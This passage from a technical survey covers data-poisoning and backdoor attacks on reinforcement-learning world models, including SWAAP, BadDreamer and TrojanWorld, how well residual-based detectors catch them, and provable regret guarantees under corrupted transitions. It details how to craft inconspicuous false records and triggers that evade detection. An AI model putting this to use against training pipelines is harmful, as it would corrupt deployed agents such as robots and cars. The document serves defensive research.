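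P is the true environment and P_ψ is the false model. θ*(ψ) is the policy that earns the highest return under the false model, and J(P, θ*(ψ)) is the return that policy earns in P. L is the average squared prediction error, so the second term penalizes models that are far from the truth. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The false model's parameters, ψ, are hard to choose because they affect the real return only through the policy the agent adopts in response. Computing exactly how that policy responds to each small change in ψ would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead let the model and the policy vary together, and require that no other policy does better in the false model. To enforce this, the attacker needs to know how a policy's return in the model changes with ψ.

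Their transition gradient theorem gives this. For a model that predicts probabilities, and a task that ends after T steps,

∇_ψ J = E [ Σ γ^t (R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + γ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})) ∇_ψ log P_ψ(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t) ]

The average is over trajectories that the policy would produce in the model, and V_{t+1} is the value of the remaining steps. The theorem describes how the return changes with the probabilities of next states, weighting each by the reward and value that follow, whereas the better-known policy gradient theorem concerns the probabilities of actions.

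We can check this with the earlier example of Start, where action a leads to Good, worth 10, with probability p = 0.8, and otherwise to Bad, worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the term in brackets is 9 for Good and 0 for Bad. The derivative of log p is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the average is 0.8 × 9 × 1.25 + 0 = 9. Lowering p by 0.01 therefore lowers the value by 0.09, the same effect as one flip in 100 records.

TD-MPC2's world model predicts a single next state and gives no probabilities, so Hu and colleagues use a second version of the theorem. This version multiplies the derivative of the value with respect to the predicted state by the derivative of the predicted state with respect to ψ.

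A fairly accurate model can still be harmful because accuracy is an average over many predictions, and control may depend on only a few. Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 demonstration in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a learned model of Cartpole, a pole-balancing task. Control became much worse, although the model fitted its validation data as well as before. But Lambert and colleagues changed the parameters directly, and an attacker with access only to data may not be able to produce the same model.

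### Turning the model into data

In the second stage, the attacker picks the records whose next states differ most from the harmful model's predictions and replaces those next states. The attacker chooses the replacements by gradient matching, a method from earlier work on poisoning image classifiers.

Fine-tuning changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest. The attacker computes two such directions, both starting from the clean model. G_target is the gradient for training on the harmful model's own predictions, and G_real is the gradient for training on the poisoned records. The attacker adjusts the false next states s̃' to minimize

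(1 − α)(1 − cos(G_real, G_target)) + α Σ (‖s̃' − s'‖ − ‖P_ψ0(s, a) − s'‖)²

where P_ψ0 is the clean pretrained model and the sum runs over the altered records. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Their lengths don't matter, which is convenient because the length depends on details such as the batch size.

The second term controls how conspicuous the changes are. It is smallest when the distance between each false next state and the true one equals the clean model's prediction error, so the attacker hides the changes within the model's ordinary error. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances this term against the match in direction.

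Both gradients are computed on the clean model, so even a perfect match would hold only for the first of many fine-tuning steps. In one humanoid-walk test with 30% of the records altered, poisoning reduced the model's relative distance from the harmful one from 0.15 to 0.11. That is only about a quarter of the distance, though Hu and colleagues describe it as recovering a substantial part of the target.

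### Results on twelve simulated tasks

Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on twelve tasks from four collections of simulated control problems, with ten random seeds each. They chose settings under which fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data would not reduce performance.

They compared SWAAP with two alternatives. In the first, the attacker skips the search for a harmful model and matches gradients to a random target, which is the true next state with each number multiplied by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. This baseline still uses the whole second stage, so comparing it with SWAAP shows what the search contributes. In the second, the attacker installs the harmful model directly, which requires write access to the agent's parameters. The table gives the average return on eight of the tasks.

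| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | Direct overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Pen-twirl-hard | 3574 | 3024 | 2771 | 2743 |
| Soccer | 1724 | 1711 | 1479 | 1555 |
| Push | 1784 | 1476 | 1641 | 1464 |
| Lift-cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 |
| Stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

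SWAAP lowered the return on all twelve tasks, by between 4% (cheetah-run) and 25% (dog-run), with a median of about 11%. Most of the poisoned agents still did their tasks reasonably well. Directly overwriting the victim's model with the harmful one usually did far more damage, so the attacker's main obstacle is getting the victim to learn the harmful model from a limited number of inconspicuous records.

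Searching for a harmful model did not always do more damage than using a random target. The clearest case was push, from the Meta-World collection, where the random target lowered the agent's score by 308 points and SWAAP lowered it by only 143. Even installing the harmful model directly did little more damage on push than the random target. The random target also did slightly more harm than SWAAP on stack-cube, and the two were almost equal on lift-cube, although on both tasks the differences are well within the variation between seeds.

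Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler attack on Push, which shifts each next state in whatever direction lowers its estimated value. It left the agent with a return of 1,666, compared with 1,641 for SWAAP, and its changes were easier to see in the data. They conclude that gradient matching is the better method, but the difference in return is small compared with the variation in both results, and the random target beat both attacks.

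### Larger effects and what they depend on

The settings used for the table prioritised stealth. With less weight on stealth, SWAAP's effect generally grew, while that of the random target levelled off. In separate humanoid-walk runs with this lower weighting, altering 1% of the records cut the average return from 866 to 844. The return fell to 739 with 5% altered, 521 with 10% and 242 with 30%. Returns varied widely between test episodes, with a standard deviation of 332 at 10%.

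More clean data weakened the attack. When Hu and colleagues kept the number of false records at 500 but enlarged the fine-tuning set from 5,000 to 25,000 records, the return recovered from 521 to 679.

Both parts of the second stage, gradient matching and record selection, seem to matter. Copying the harmful model's predictions into the selected records without matching gradients resulted in a return of 727, compared with 521 for SWAAP. In the stealthier setting, choosing records at random instead of by their disagreement with the harmful model raised the return from 775 to 822.

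The length of the plans had a striking effect. With 512 candidate sequences of three actions, poisoning reduced the return from 855 to 594 in this test. With sequences of six actions, it fell from 687 to 49. Doubling the number of candidates didn't help much, since the six-step planner then fell from 812 to 87. Each figure comes from only ten episodes, but the pattern fits the way model errors accumulate when one prediction becomes the input for the next. (At nine steps the clean agent could barely walk, so those results say little about poisoning.)

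### Screening the data before training

A developer who still has the pretrained model can use it to check new records. An unusually large distance between the recorded next state and the model's prediction (the residual) suggests an error or an attack.

Hu and colleagues report the average residual as a share of the prediction's size. After poisoning, it rose only from 0.080 to 0.081 on push and stayed at 0.090 on humanoid-walk. But these averages cover the whole fine-tuning set, 90% of which is unaltered. On cheetah-run the average rose from 0.028 to 0.034, so the altered records' residuals must have risen by about 0.06, to roughly three times the usual level. A developer checking records one by one might notice this even though the average looks normal.

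They also tried CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that looks for small deviations that persist. It goes through a trajectory in order, keeps a running total of how far each residual is above or below a normal level, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A trajectory is suspicious if its running total reaches a high maximum.

The table shows the results for two attack settings. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned trajectory above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

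| Task and attack | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, little weight on stealth | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Push, stealth given priority | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid-walk, little weight on stealth | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid-walk, stealth given priority | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

On push, CUSUM detected crude versions of the attack but was almost useless against careful ones. The humanoid-walk figures are rough because that test used only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories, so 10% represents a single trajectory.

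These detectors are a weak test of SWAAP because they measure only the size of the residuals, which the attack's second stage explicitly keeps normal. Hu and colleagues did not adapt the detectors to the attack, and they acknowledge that stronger ones may succeed where theirs failed. A detector that also measured the direction of the residuals might do better, since the false next states have to push the model towards a common target, while ordinary errors need not.

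Wang and colleagues recommend that developers keep new experience in a separate, versioned buffer before training on it, with a history of where each record came from and who changed it. These measures don't depend on recognizing false records. If developers discover an attack later, they can remove the affected records and return to an earlier model.

### Trimming and run-time monitoring

Another defence, TRIM, repeatedly discards the records with the largest residuals during training. In Hu and colleagues' test on humanoid-walk, removing 20% of the records this way made the attack more damaging, lowering the poisoned agent's return from 521 to 183.

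Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean records and kept false ones. Even if all 1,000 discarded records had been clean, the poisoned fraction would have risen only from 10% to 12.5%, which seems too small an increase to explain the whole drop. Trimming may also remove the most informative records, because fine-tuning is meant to correct the old model with true next states that it predicted poorly.

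Once the agent is running, it can compare each prediction with what happens. SWAAP's effects were clearer in this comparison. The relative prediction error rose from 0.080 to 0.171 on push and from 0.019 to 0.068 on lift-cube, but only from 0.056 to 0.061 on dog-walk. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the poisoned model is indistinguishable from a clean one. They regard monitoring as a late defence because the agent may already have done harm by the time anyone notices. They measured these errors without testing an alarm, so it remains unclear how quickly a monitor would react or how often ordinary changes in the environment would trigger false alarms.

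### Keeping trajectories consistent

In the variant of SWAAP that keeps neighbouring records consistent, the attacker changes a state both where it ends one record and where it begins the next. The false state must then also be a plausible starting point for what the agent really did next, so the attacker adds the prediction error for the following transition to the gradient.

On humanoid-walk, with 5% of the transitions selected, the return fell from 868 to 784. The main version of the attack lowered it to 775 with 10% selected. Hu and colleagues say that the attack is weaker under this constraint, as one would expect with less freedom to choose false states, but these two results differ by less than the variation between runs. The budgets are also hard to compare, because each selected transition now affects two records. The constraint makes the changes more visible, with the average residual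 rising from about 0.090 in clean data to 0.102.

### Access and other architectures

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, pretrained parameters and training loss, and can collect clean data from the same environment. Hu and colleagues present this white-box access as a worst case. Such access is realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model with public parameters, but much less so when the model is private.

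The attacker also edits latent states, but a robot's log normally contains sensor readings or images. To poison such a log, the attacker would need to find a false reading that the encoder turns into the desired latent state. In a preliminary test, the attacker built false readings using a model trained only on soccer, and the victim fine-tuned a different model that covered many tasks. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push. The spread of returns was larger than either drop, so this is only early evidence that the attack can transfer.

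Hu and colleagues tested one other architecture, DINO-WM, which predicts features of images and plans actions to reach a goal shown in a picture. With 15% of the records altered, its success rate at pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from 92% to 77%. All the tests were in simulation, and as Wang and colleagues note, they don't cover an agent that acts on a poisoned model, collects new data and trains again. New true records might correct the model, or the agent's poor behaviour might keep it away from the states where the model needs correcting.

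### Steering an agent through its world model

SWAAP only makes the agent perform worse. In small environments, an attacker can sometimes make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen, but Hu and colleagues did not attempt this with a deep world model. Other work from 2026 comes closer to that kind of control, mostly by using backdoors.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of a video model that predicts what a car's front camera will see next. Each training clip has four frames of context and four future frames. In 5% of the clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider into the context but left the future frames unchanged, without the rider. Strictly speaking, this is state poisoning, because the future frames are real, but the model still learns a false transition in which such riders vanish.

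In 92.5% of tests with a rider in all four context frames, the predicted future contained no rider. A separate module, trained only on true driving data, used these predictions to choose the car's path. In 86.2% of the tests, the rider vanished from the prediction and the module chose to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped. The tests used recorded video, so they measured planned paths that no car drove.

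A world model can also poison an agent that trains inside it. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, the attacker alters some of the images from which the model's simulations start, without changing the model's parameters. The simulated future then becomes incoherent unless the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. Rathbun and colleagues trained a policy inside DINO-WM with 5% of the starting images altered. It learned to take the chosen action when it saw the trigger, and otherwise performed as well as a policy trained without poisoning. Because the world model itself produces the false next states, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes such models as a possible "poisoning source".

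An attacker who publishes a pretrained model doesn't need access to anyone's data. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into three kinds of agent, including TD-MPC2, with a magenta ball as the trigger. TD-MPC2's behavior moved close to the attacker's chosen action while the ball was in view and largely recovered once the ball was gone. DreamerV3, an agent with a longer memory, often kept following the attacker's action after the ball disappeared.

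*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studied victims who download a poisoned world model and then use only clean data. In one test, the victim trained a new policy inside the model to make a simulated figure walk. The policy earned a return of 961 normally and 42 when the trigger appeared, although the victim had never trained on an image that contained the trigger. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data preserved normal performance but did not remove the backdoor. More aggressive fine-tuning could remove it, but only after seriously damaging the agent's normal control.

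## What a learner can still guarantee

A learner can limit its losses without identifying the false records, provided that the attacker is limited too. This is useful because CUSUM missed almost all of the careful attacks on world models, and discarding suspicious records made one poisoned agent perform worse. Most work on such guarantees bounds the learner's regret over T episodes, measured against the best policy for the true environment.

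The online results cover environment manipulation, in which the adversary changes which state the agent actually moves to. Some of the offline results also cover edited logs.

### When the adversary can change every transition

If the adversary can choose a new transition kernel and new rewards for every episode, there is no single true environment, so regret compares the learner with the fixed policy that would have done best across all episodes.

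With full feedback, the learner finds out after each episode what every action would have done. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm for this setting whose regret grows roughly with the square root of time. The algorithm requires a mixing assumption, meaning that the agent's starting point soon stops mattering. Its computation also grows with the number of policies the learner compares itself with, which is enormous even for small environments. The paper shows that finding an efficient algorithm for the general problem is as hard as learning parity with noise, which is hard enough that cryptographers have built encryption schemes on it.

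Real agents usually receive bandit feedback, meaning they see only the results of their own actions. Tian and colleagues proved in 2021 that low regret is impossible with such feedback, even with unlimited computing power. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour explain in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) that regret must grow exponentially with episode length. They cite a worst-case regret of about √((SA)^H K) for S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, when the comparison includes policies that remember the whole episode.

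With four states, two actions and ten steps, this falls below the largest possible loss only after about ten million episodes. With twenty steps, it takes about three quadrillion episodes.

### Secretly relabelling the states

An attacker can also defeat a learner with data that look entirely ordinary. In one version of the attack in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the attacker picks a secret random permutation of the states before training and applies it to every state the learner observes. If state 1 becomes state 3 in one record, it becomes state 3 in all of them. Neighbouring records therefore agree, and the transition frequencies converge as they would in any environment. As a result, the learner estimates an accurate kernel for the permuted environment instead of the real one.

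A learner that knew the permutation could reverse it. But if every relabelled version of the environment was equally likely to begin with, the estimated kernel gives no clue to which version is real, however many records the learner collects. The expected loss in the value of its policy is then at least

g × P_e

where P_e is the chance that the learner's best guess at the true kernel is wrong, and g is the least it can lose by following any policy other than the best one. Each possible kernel must have a different best policy.

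The paper bounds P_e with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

P_e ≥ (remaining uncertainty in bits − 1) / log₂(number of possible kernels)

Three states have six permutations. If the data contain no information about which one is correct, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so the probability of error, P_e, is at least 1.58/2.58 = 0.61. The actual chance of guessing wrong is 5/6, or 0.83, and no defence can reduce it.

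Few attackers could carry out this relabelling attack. They would have to alter the states at both the start and end of every recorded transition, so a cap on the fraction of poisoned records would rule the attack out. They would also have to stop relabelling when training ends. If they continued, the agent would still perform well, because the states' names don't matter as long as they stay the same.

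The learner must also have no other way to recognize a state. A self-driving car can tell a street from a crash by its camera images, and even a few true records could rule out most permutations. Rewards can reveal the permutation too. In the paper's three-state test, the rewards are between 1.0 and 1.3 in the first state, 2.0 and 2.3 in the second, and 3.0 and 3.3 in the third, and the attacker leaves them unchanged. A learner that knew this reward table could work out the permutation after visiting two states. The regret bound doesn't account for this because it assumes the estimated kernel is the learner's only evidence.

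In a more plausible version of the same idea, the attacker manipulates the environment. An army tosses a coin to decide whether to switch on its air defences while enemy drones are probing its territory, so the enemy learns nothing about its real defences. In a small numerical example with two possible kernels, this kind of attack reduced the value the learner could obtain by about 44%.

### Regret when corruption is limited

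Useful guarantees require a limit on the corruption level C, the total amount by which the adversary distorts the environment. In 2019, *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* gave the first such guarantee for corrupted transitions with bandit feedback. In that paper, C is the number of episodes in which the adversary interferes, and the learner knows neither C nor which episodes are affected.

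Ordinary learners are fragile in this setting because the adversary can interfere in the first episodes, when learners do most of their exploring. A learner that gives up on a good action then may never return to it. The 2019 method runs several learners in parallel. Some settle on a policy quickly, while others tolerate more corruption and correct the fast learners' mistakes. The method's regret is about (1 + C)√T + C², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the environment.

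Chen and colleagues measured the size of each change instead of counting episodes, and kept separate totals for rewards (C^r) and transitions (C^p). To get C^p, they take the largest change in next-state probabilities at each step of an episode, over all states and actions, and add these up. If the adversary must act before seeing the learner's policy for the episode, the regret is about

√T + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r)

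On its own, reward corruption of 100 adds 100 to this bound, while transition corruption of 100 adds 10,100. If the adversary can act after seeing the policy and the agent's actions, the last term becomes (C^p + C^r)², and the advantage of facing only reward corruption disappears.

The extra penalty for transition corruption came from the earlier method. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) achieves a regret of about √T + C with both kinds of corruption, again without knowing C. Its algorithm uses several learners, each designed for a different guess at C. A learner built for a high guess is safe but inefficient if there is little corruption, and one built for a low guess is efficient but may fail. The algorithm samples among them and compares their results to find out which guesses are tenable. The result assumes that the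 adversary acts before seeing what the learner does in the current episode.

The table gives the three bounds for a million episodes, each with a reward of at most 1. The values leave out constants and the size of the environment, and the papers define C differently, so only the pattern matters.

| C | (1 + C)√T + C² (2019) | √T + C² (Chen and colleagues) | √T + C (Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
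| 10 | 11,100 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 2,000 |

Apart from the omitted factors, no learner can guarantee a better bound than √T + C, because Wu and colleagues proved a matching lower bound in 2021.

The guarantee is useful only if C grows more slowly than T. An adversary who controls a single state in every episode makes C proportional to T, even if the rest of the environment never changes. Schlisselberg and colleagues offer an alternative for such cases, for example a communication network with one vulnerable router. In their model the adversary has complete control of Λ fixed steps in each episode, and the other steps follow a fixed kernel. When the learner knows which steps are vulnerable and they are consecutive, its regret is about

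H √(K (SA)^(Λ+1))

With four states, two actions and one vulnerable step, the regret bound becomes smaller than the largest possible loss after about 64 episodes. With five vulnerable steps, this takes about 260,000 episodes. A learner that doesn't know which steps are vulnerable can still get a guarantee, but its regret bound grows with K^(2/3) instead of √K, where K is the number of episodes.

### Protecting a learned model

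Ye and colleagues developed the first corruption guarantees for learners that fit a general model of the environment by maximum likelihood, in both online and offline settings. Their learner is given the rewards and the adversary changes only transitions, so the results isolate the effect of false dynamics.

The learner starts with a set of candidate models that includes the true one, and looks for the model under which the recorded next states are most probable. In the tabular case, counting transitions gives this model. The learner then keeps a confidence set of all candidates that fit the data almost as well as the best one. From this set, it picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted reward, and follows that policy. If the prediction is wrong, the next records will help rule the model out.

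Corruption can push the true model out of the confidence set. A false record is most dangerous where the learner has little other evidence, so Ye and colleagues divide each record's log-likelihood by

σ = max(1, U/α)

U measures the learner's uncertainty about the action in that state. It is large when models that agree on the earlier data disagree about what happens next. If the learner stores states and actions in a table, U is roughly 1/√n after n earlier records of the same action in the same state. With α = 0.1, a record gets a fifth of the normal weight after four earlier records and full weight after 100. A learner that expects more corruption sets a smaller α, so an action needs more evidence before its records get full weight.

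Earlier work had used similar weights for model-free learners, which estimate values by regression. A false record harms the regression fit by the amount of corruption multiplied by the difference between the estimated and true values at that point. Uncertainty limits this difference, so dividing by uncertainty cancels it.

This doesn't carry over directly to likelihood, because the logarithm of a small probability can be a very large negative number. Suppose a left turn leads to a crash one time in a million, and a rival model puts the chance at 0.2. A single false crash shifts the log-likelihood in favour of the rival by ln(0.2/0.000001) = 12.2. Each true record of a safe turn shifts it back by only −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so it takes 55 safe turns to cancel one false crash.

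Ye and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that every candidate's probability for any next state is within a factor of B of the true one. They replace the logarithm with a simpler upper bound and treat the next states the adversary made more likely separately from those it made less likely. This again gives a product of uncertainty and corruption, which the weights can control.

They also measure corruption by ratios. If the adversary changes the kernel from P to P_t in episode t, the corruption at that step is

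c_t = max |P_t(s'|s, a) / P(s'|s, a) − 1|

where the maximum is over the next states that are possible under P. C limits the sum of c_t over all episodes, separately for each step of the episode. Only the states and actions that the agent actually visits count.

At Start, lowering action a's chance of reaching Good from 0.8 to 0.49 raises its chance of reaching Bad from 0.2 to 0.51, so c_t = 0.51/0.2 − 1 = 1.55. Raising the chance of a crash from one in a million to 0.2 gives c_t = 199,999 for a single turn, although the total change in probability is only 0.4. An adversary who makes very rare events common therefore adds a huge amount to C, and the guarantee offers almost no protection against such attacks.

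With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner's regret is at most about

H log B √(T log|M| × ED) + C × H × ED

|M| is the number of candidate models. ED, the eluder dimension, is the number of surprises the learner can meet before its past records determine its predictions elsewhere. For linear MDPs with d features, ED is proportional to d, so corruption adds at most about CHd.

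They also prove that every algorithm, even one that knows C, must lose at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64 in some environment once T is large enough. In the proof, one of d actions reaches a goal with probability 3/4, and the others reach it with probability 1/4. The adversary can make the good action behave like the others C/2 times, because each time uses 2 units of corruption. The learner has to try each action about that often before it can tell them apart, and each wrong choice loses half a unit of reward on average. This can happen separately at almost every step of the episode, so the bound grows with H. With d = 10, H = 10 and C = 100, the lower bound is about 112. The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way with C, H and d, so no other method can do much better against this kind of corruption in the worst case.

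### Guarantees from a fixed log

An offline learner can't test a promising model by acting, so Ye and colleagues' offline version is pessimistic. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models in the confidence set. The learner calculates weights for the whole log by starting with equal ones and updating them until they stop changing much.

If the log covers the environment well, the gap between this policy's value and the best possible value is at most about

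H log B √(log|M| / (n × Cov)) + C × H / (n × Cov)

where n is the number of trajectories. Cov measures how well the log can tell any two candidate models apart, and is at best about 1/d for linear models. The second term is the cost of corruption. Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form without the factor H, so the cost can't shrink faster than C/n for a given level of coverage.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, had already obtained a C/n term for model-free learners that know C. Their result requires only that the log cover the best policy, not the whole environment.

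Collecting more data helps only if C grows more slowly than n. Suppose H = 10, Cov = 0.1 and C = 100. With 10,000 trajectories, the corruption term is about 1, which is the most reward an episode can give, so there is no guarantee. With a million trajectories, the term drops to 0.01. But if the adversary keeps corrupting the same proportion of the data, C rises to 10,000 and the term is 1 again.

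Zhang and colleagues proved that this remaining error affects every algorithm. If an attacker can replace a fraction f of the records in a linear MDP with d features, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times dHf, even with infinite data. For an ordinary table, d is the number of state-action pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the records can make any useful guarantee impossible.

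The reason is that two different environments can produce the same log. After the 31 flips at Start, 49 of the 100 records of action a end in Good. An untouched log would look the same if a really reached Good 49% of the time. In that environment b is slightly better, but in the original a is much better, so a learner that sees only the log can't be right in both cases. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses false rewards, but the same argument applies to false next states.

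Their robust-regression learner comes close to this limit when every feature is well represented in the log, and it doesn't need to know f. When coverage is poor, the learner also has to penalize actions with little data, and to set the penalty it must know f or a close upper bound on it. Its error then grows with √f instead of f, so poisoning 1% of the records contributes a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

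No algorithm can avoid needing this information when coverage is poor. Suppose 1% of a log records one action, always with a reward of 1, while the records of a second action have an average reward of 0.5. The first action is better if the log is clean, but it might really earn 0 if an attacker falsified that 1%. A learner that does well on clean logs has to choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if that action really earns 0. An online learner could find out which action is better by trying the first one more often, which is why Wei and colleagues' learner doesn't need to know C.

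These error bounds grow with the number of features, d, and modern learners may have more features than trajectories. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) showed that a learner can replace d with a much smaller number, s, if only s of the features affect rewards and transitions, even if it doesn't know which ones. When the log covers only the best policy, the error from corruption then grows with √(sf) instead of √(df). If 10 of 10,000 features matter, √(sf) is about 32 times smaller than √(df).

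The usual method of penalizing each action separately fails here because a learner that doesn't know which features matter sets the penalties too high. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, in which one part of the learner evaluates a whole policy pessimistically and another improves it. Even on clean data, their error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

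### Distributionally robust learning has a different aim

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning assumes that the training data are clean but that the environment may change slightly after deployment, so it doesn't address poisoned data. The learner builds a set of transition kernels around the one it estimated and looks for the policy that does best under the worst kernel in the set.

Suppose the learner allows for its estimates of the chance of reaching Good from Start to be off by up to 0.31 in either direction. From the poisoned log, it estimates this chance at 0.49 for a and 0.50 for b. In the worst case the chances are 0.18 and 0.19, so a is worth 1.62 and b is worth 1.71, and the learner chooses b. The true kernel, under which a is worth 7.2 and b is worth 4.5, is within the range the learner allows for. The learner's guarantee of at least 1.71 is therefore correct, but the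 learner still makes the choice the attacker wanted.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Ye and colleagues assume that the adversary, like Li and colleagues' attacker, never sends the agent to a state that was impossible under the true kernel. Many of the simulated robots in the deep reinforcement learning experiments are deterministic, so under this assumption the adversary can't change anything. These bounds therefore don't apply to the noise and adversarial next states that did so much damage in those experiments. Zhang and colleagues don't need this assumption because they count altered records instead of comparing probabilities.

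Ye and colleagues' adversary also differs from someone editing a log because it must change the transition probabilities after seeing the state and action but before seeing the outcome. An attacker who reads the finished log can choose to alter only the records that ended in Good.

Offline learning is most useful for actions that are too dangerous to try, but these actions also have the fewest records, so good coverage is hardest to get. For these actions, an attacker needs the fewest edits and the bounds are weakest.

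A learner can't determine the total corruption C from its data, so Ye and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance in advance. If C is below the tolerance, the guarantee holds with the tolerance in place of C. Otherwise there is no guarantee. Online, a tolerance of around √T over T episodes adds almost nothing to the learner's regret, which would grow at that rate anyway. For a million episodes, this allows a total corruption of roughly 1,000. Offline, developers may be able to estimate a limit from how they collected the data. If they believe an intruder could control at most one of their 20 robots, and each robot supplies the same number of records, then the corrupted fraction f is at most 5%.

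Many of the strongest guarantees also come from algorithms that can't run on large problems. Chen and colleagues' method treats every policy as a separate option. Ye and colleagues' method searches all the candidate models in every episode, and its uncertainty weights are also hard to calculate. They suggest training several models from different random starting points and using how much the models disagree in place of U, but they leave a practical algorithm to future work. Tran and colleagues offer two estimators for logs with poor coverage. The more accurate one has a squared error that grows with f, but it takes too long to compute in general. The other is faster, but its squared error grows with √f.
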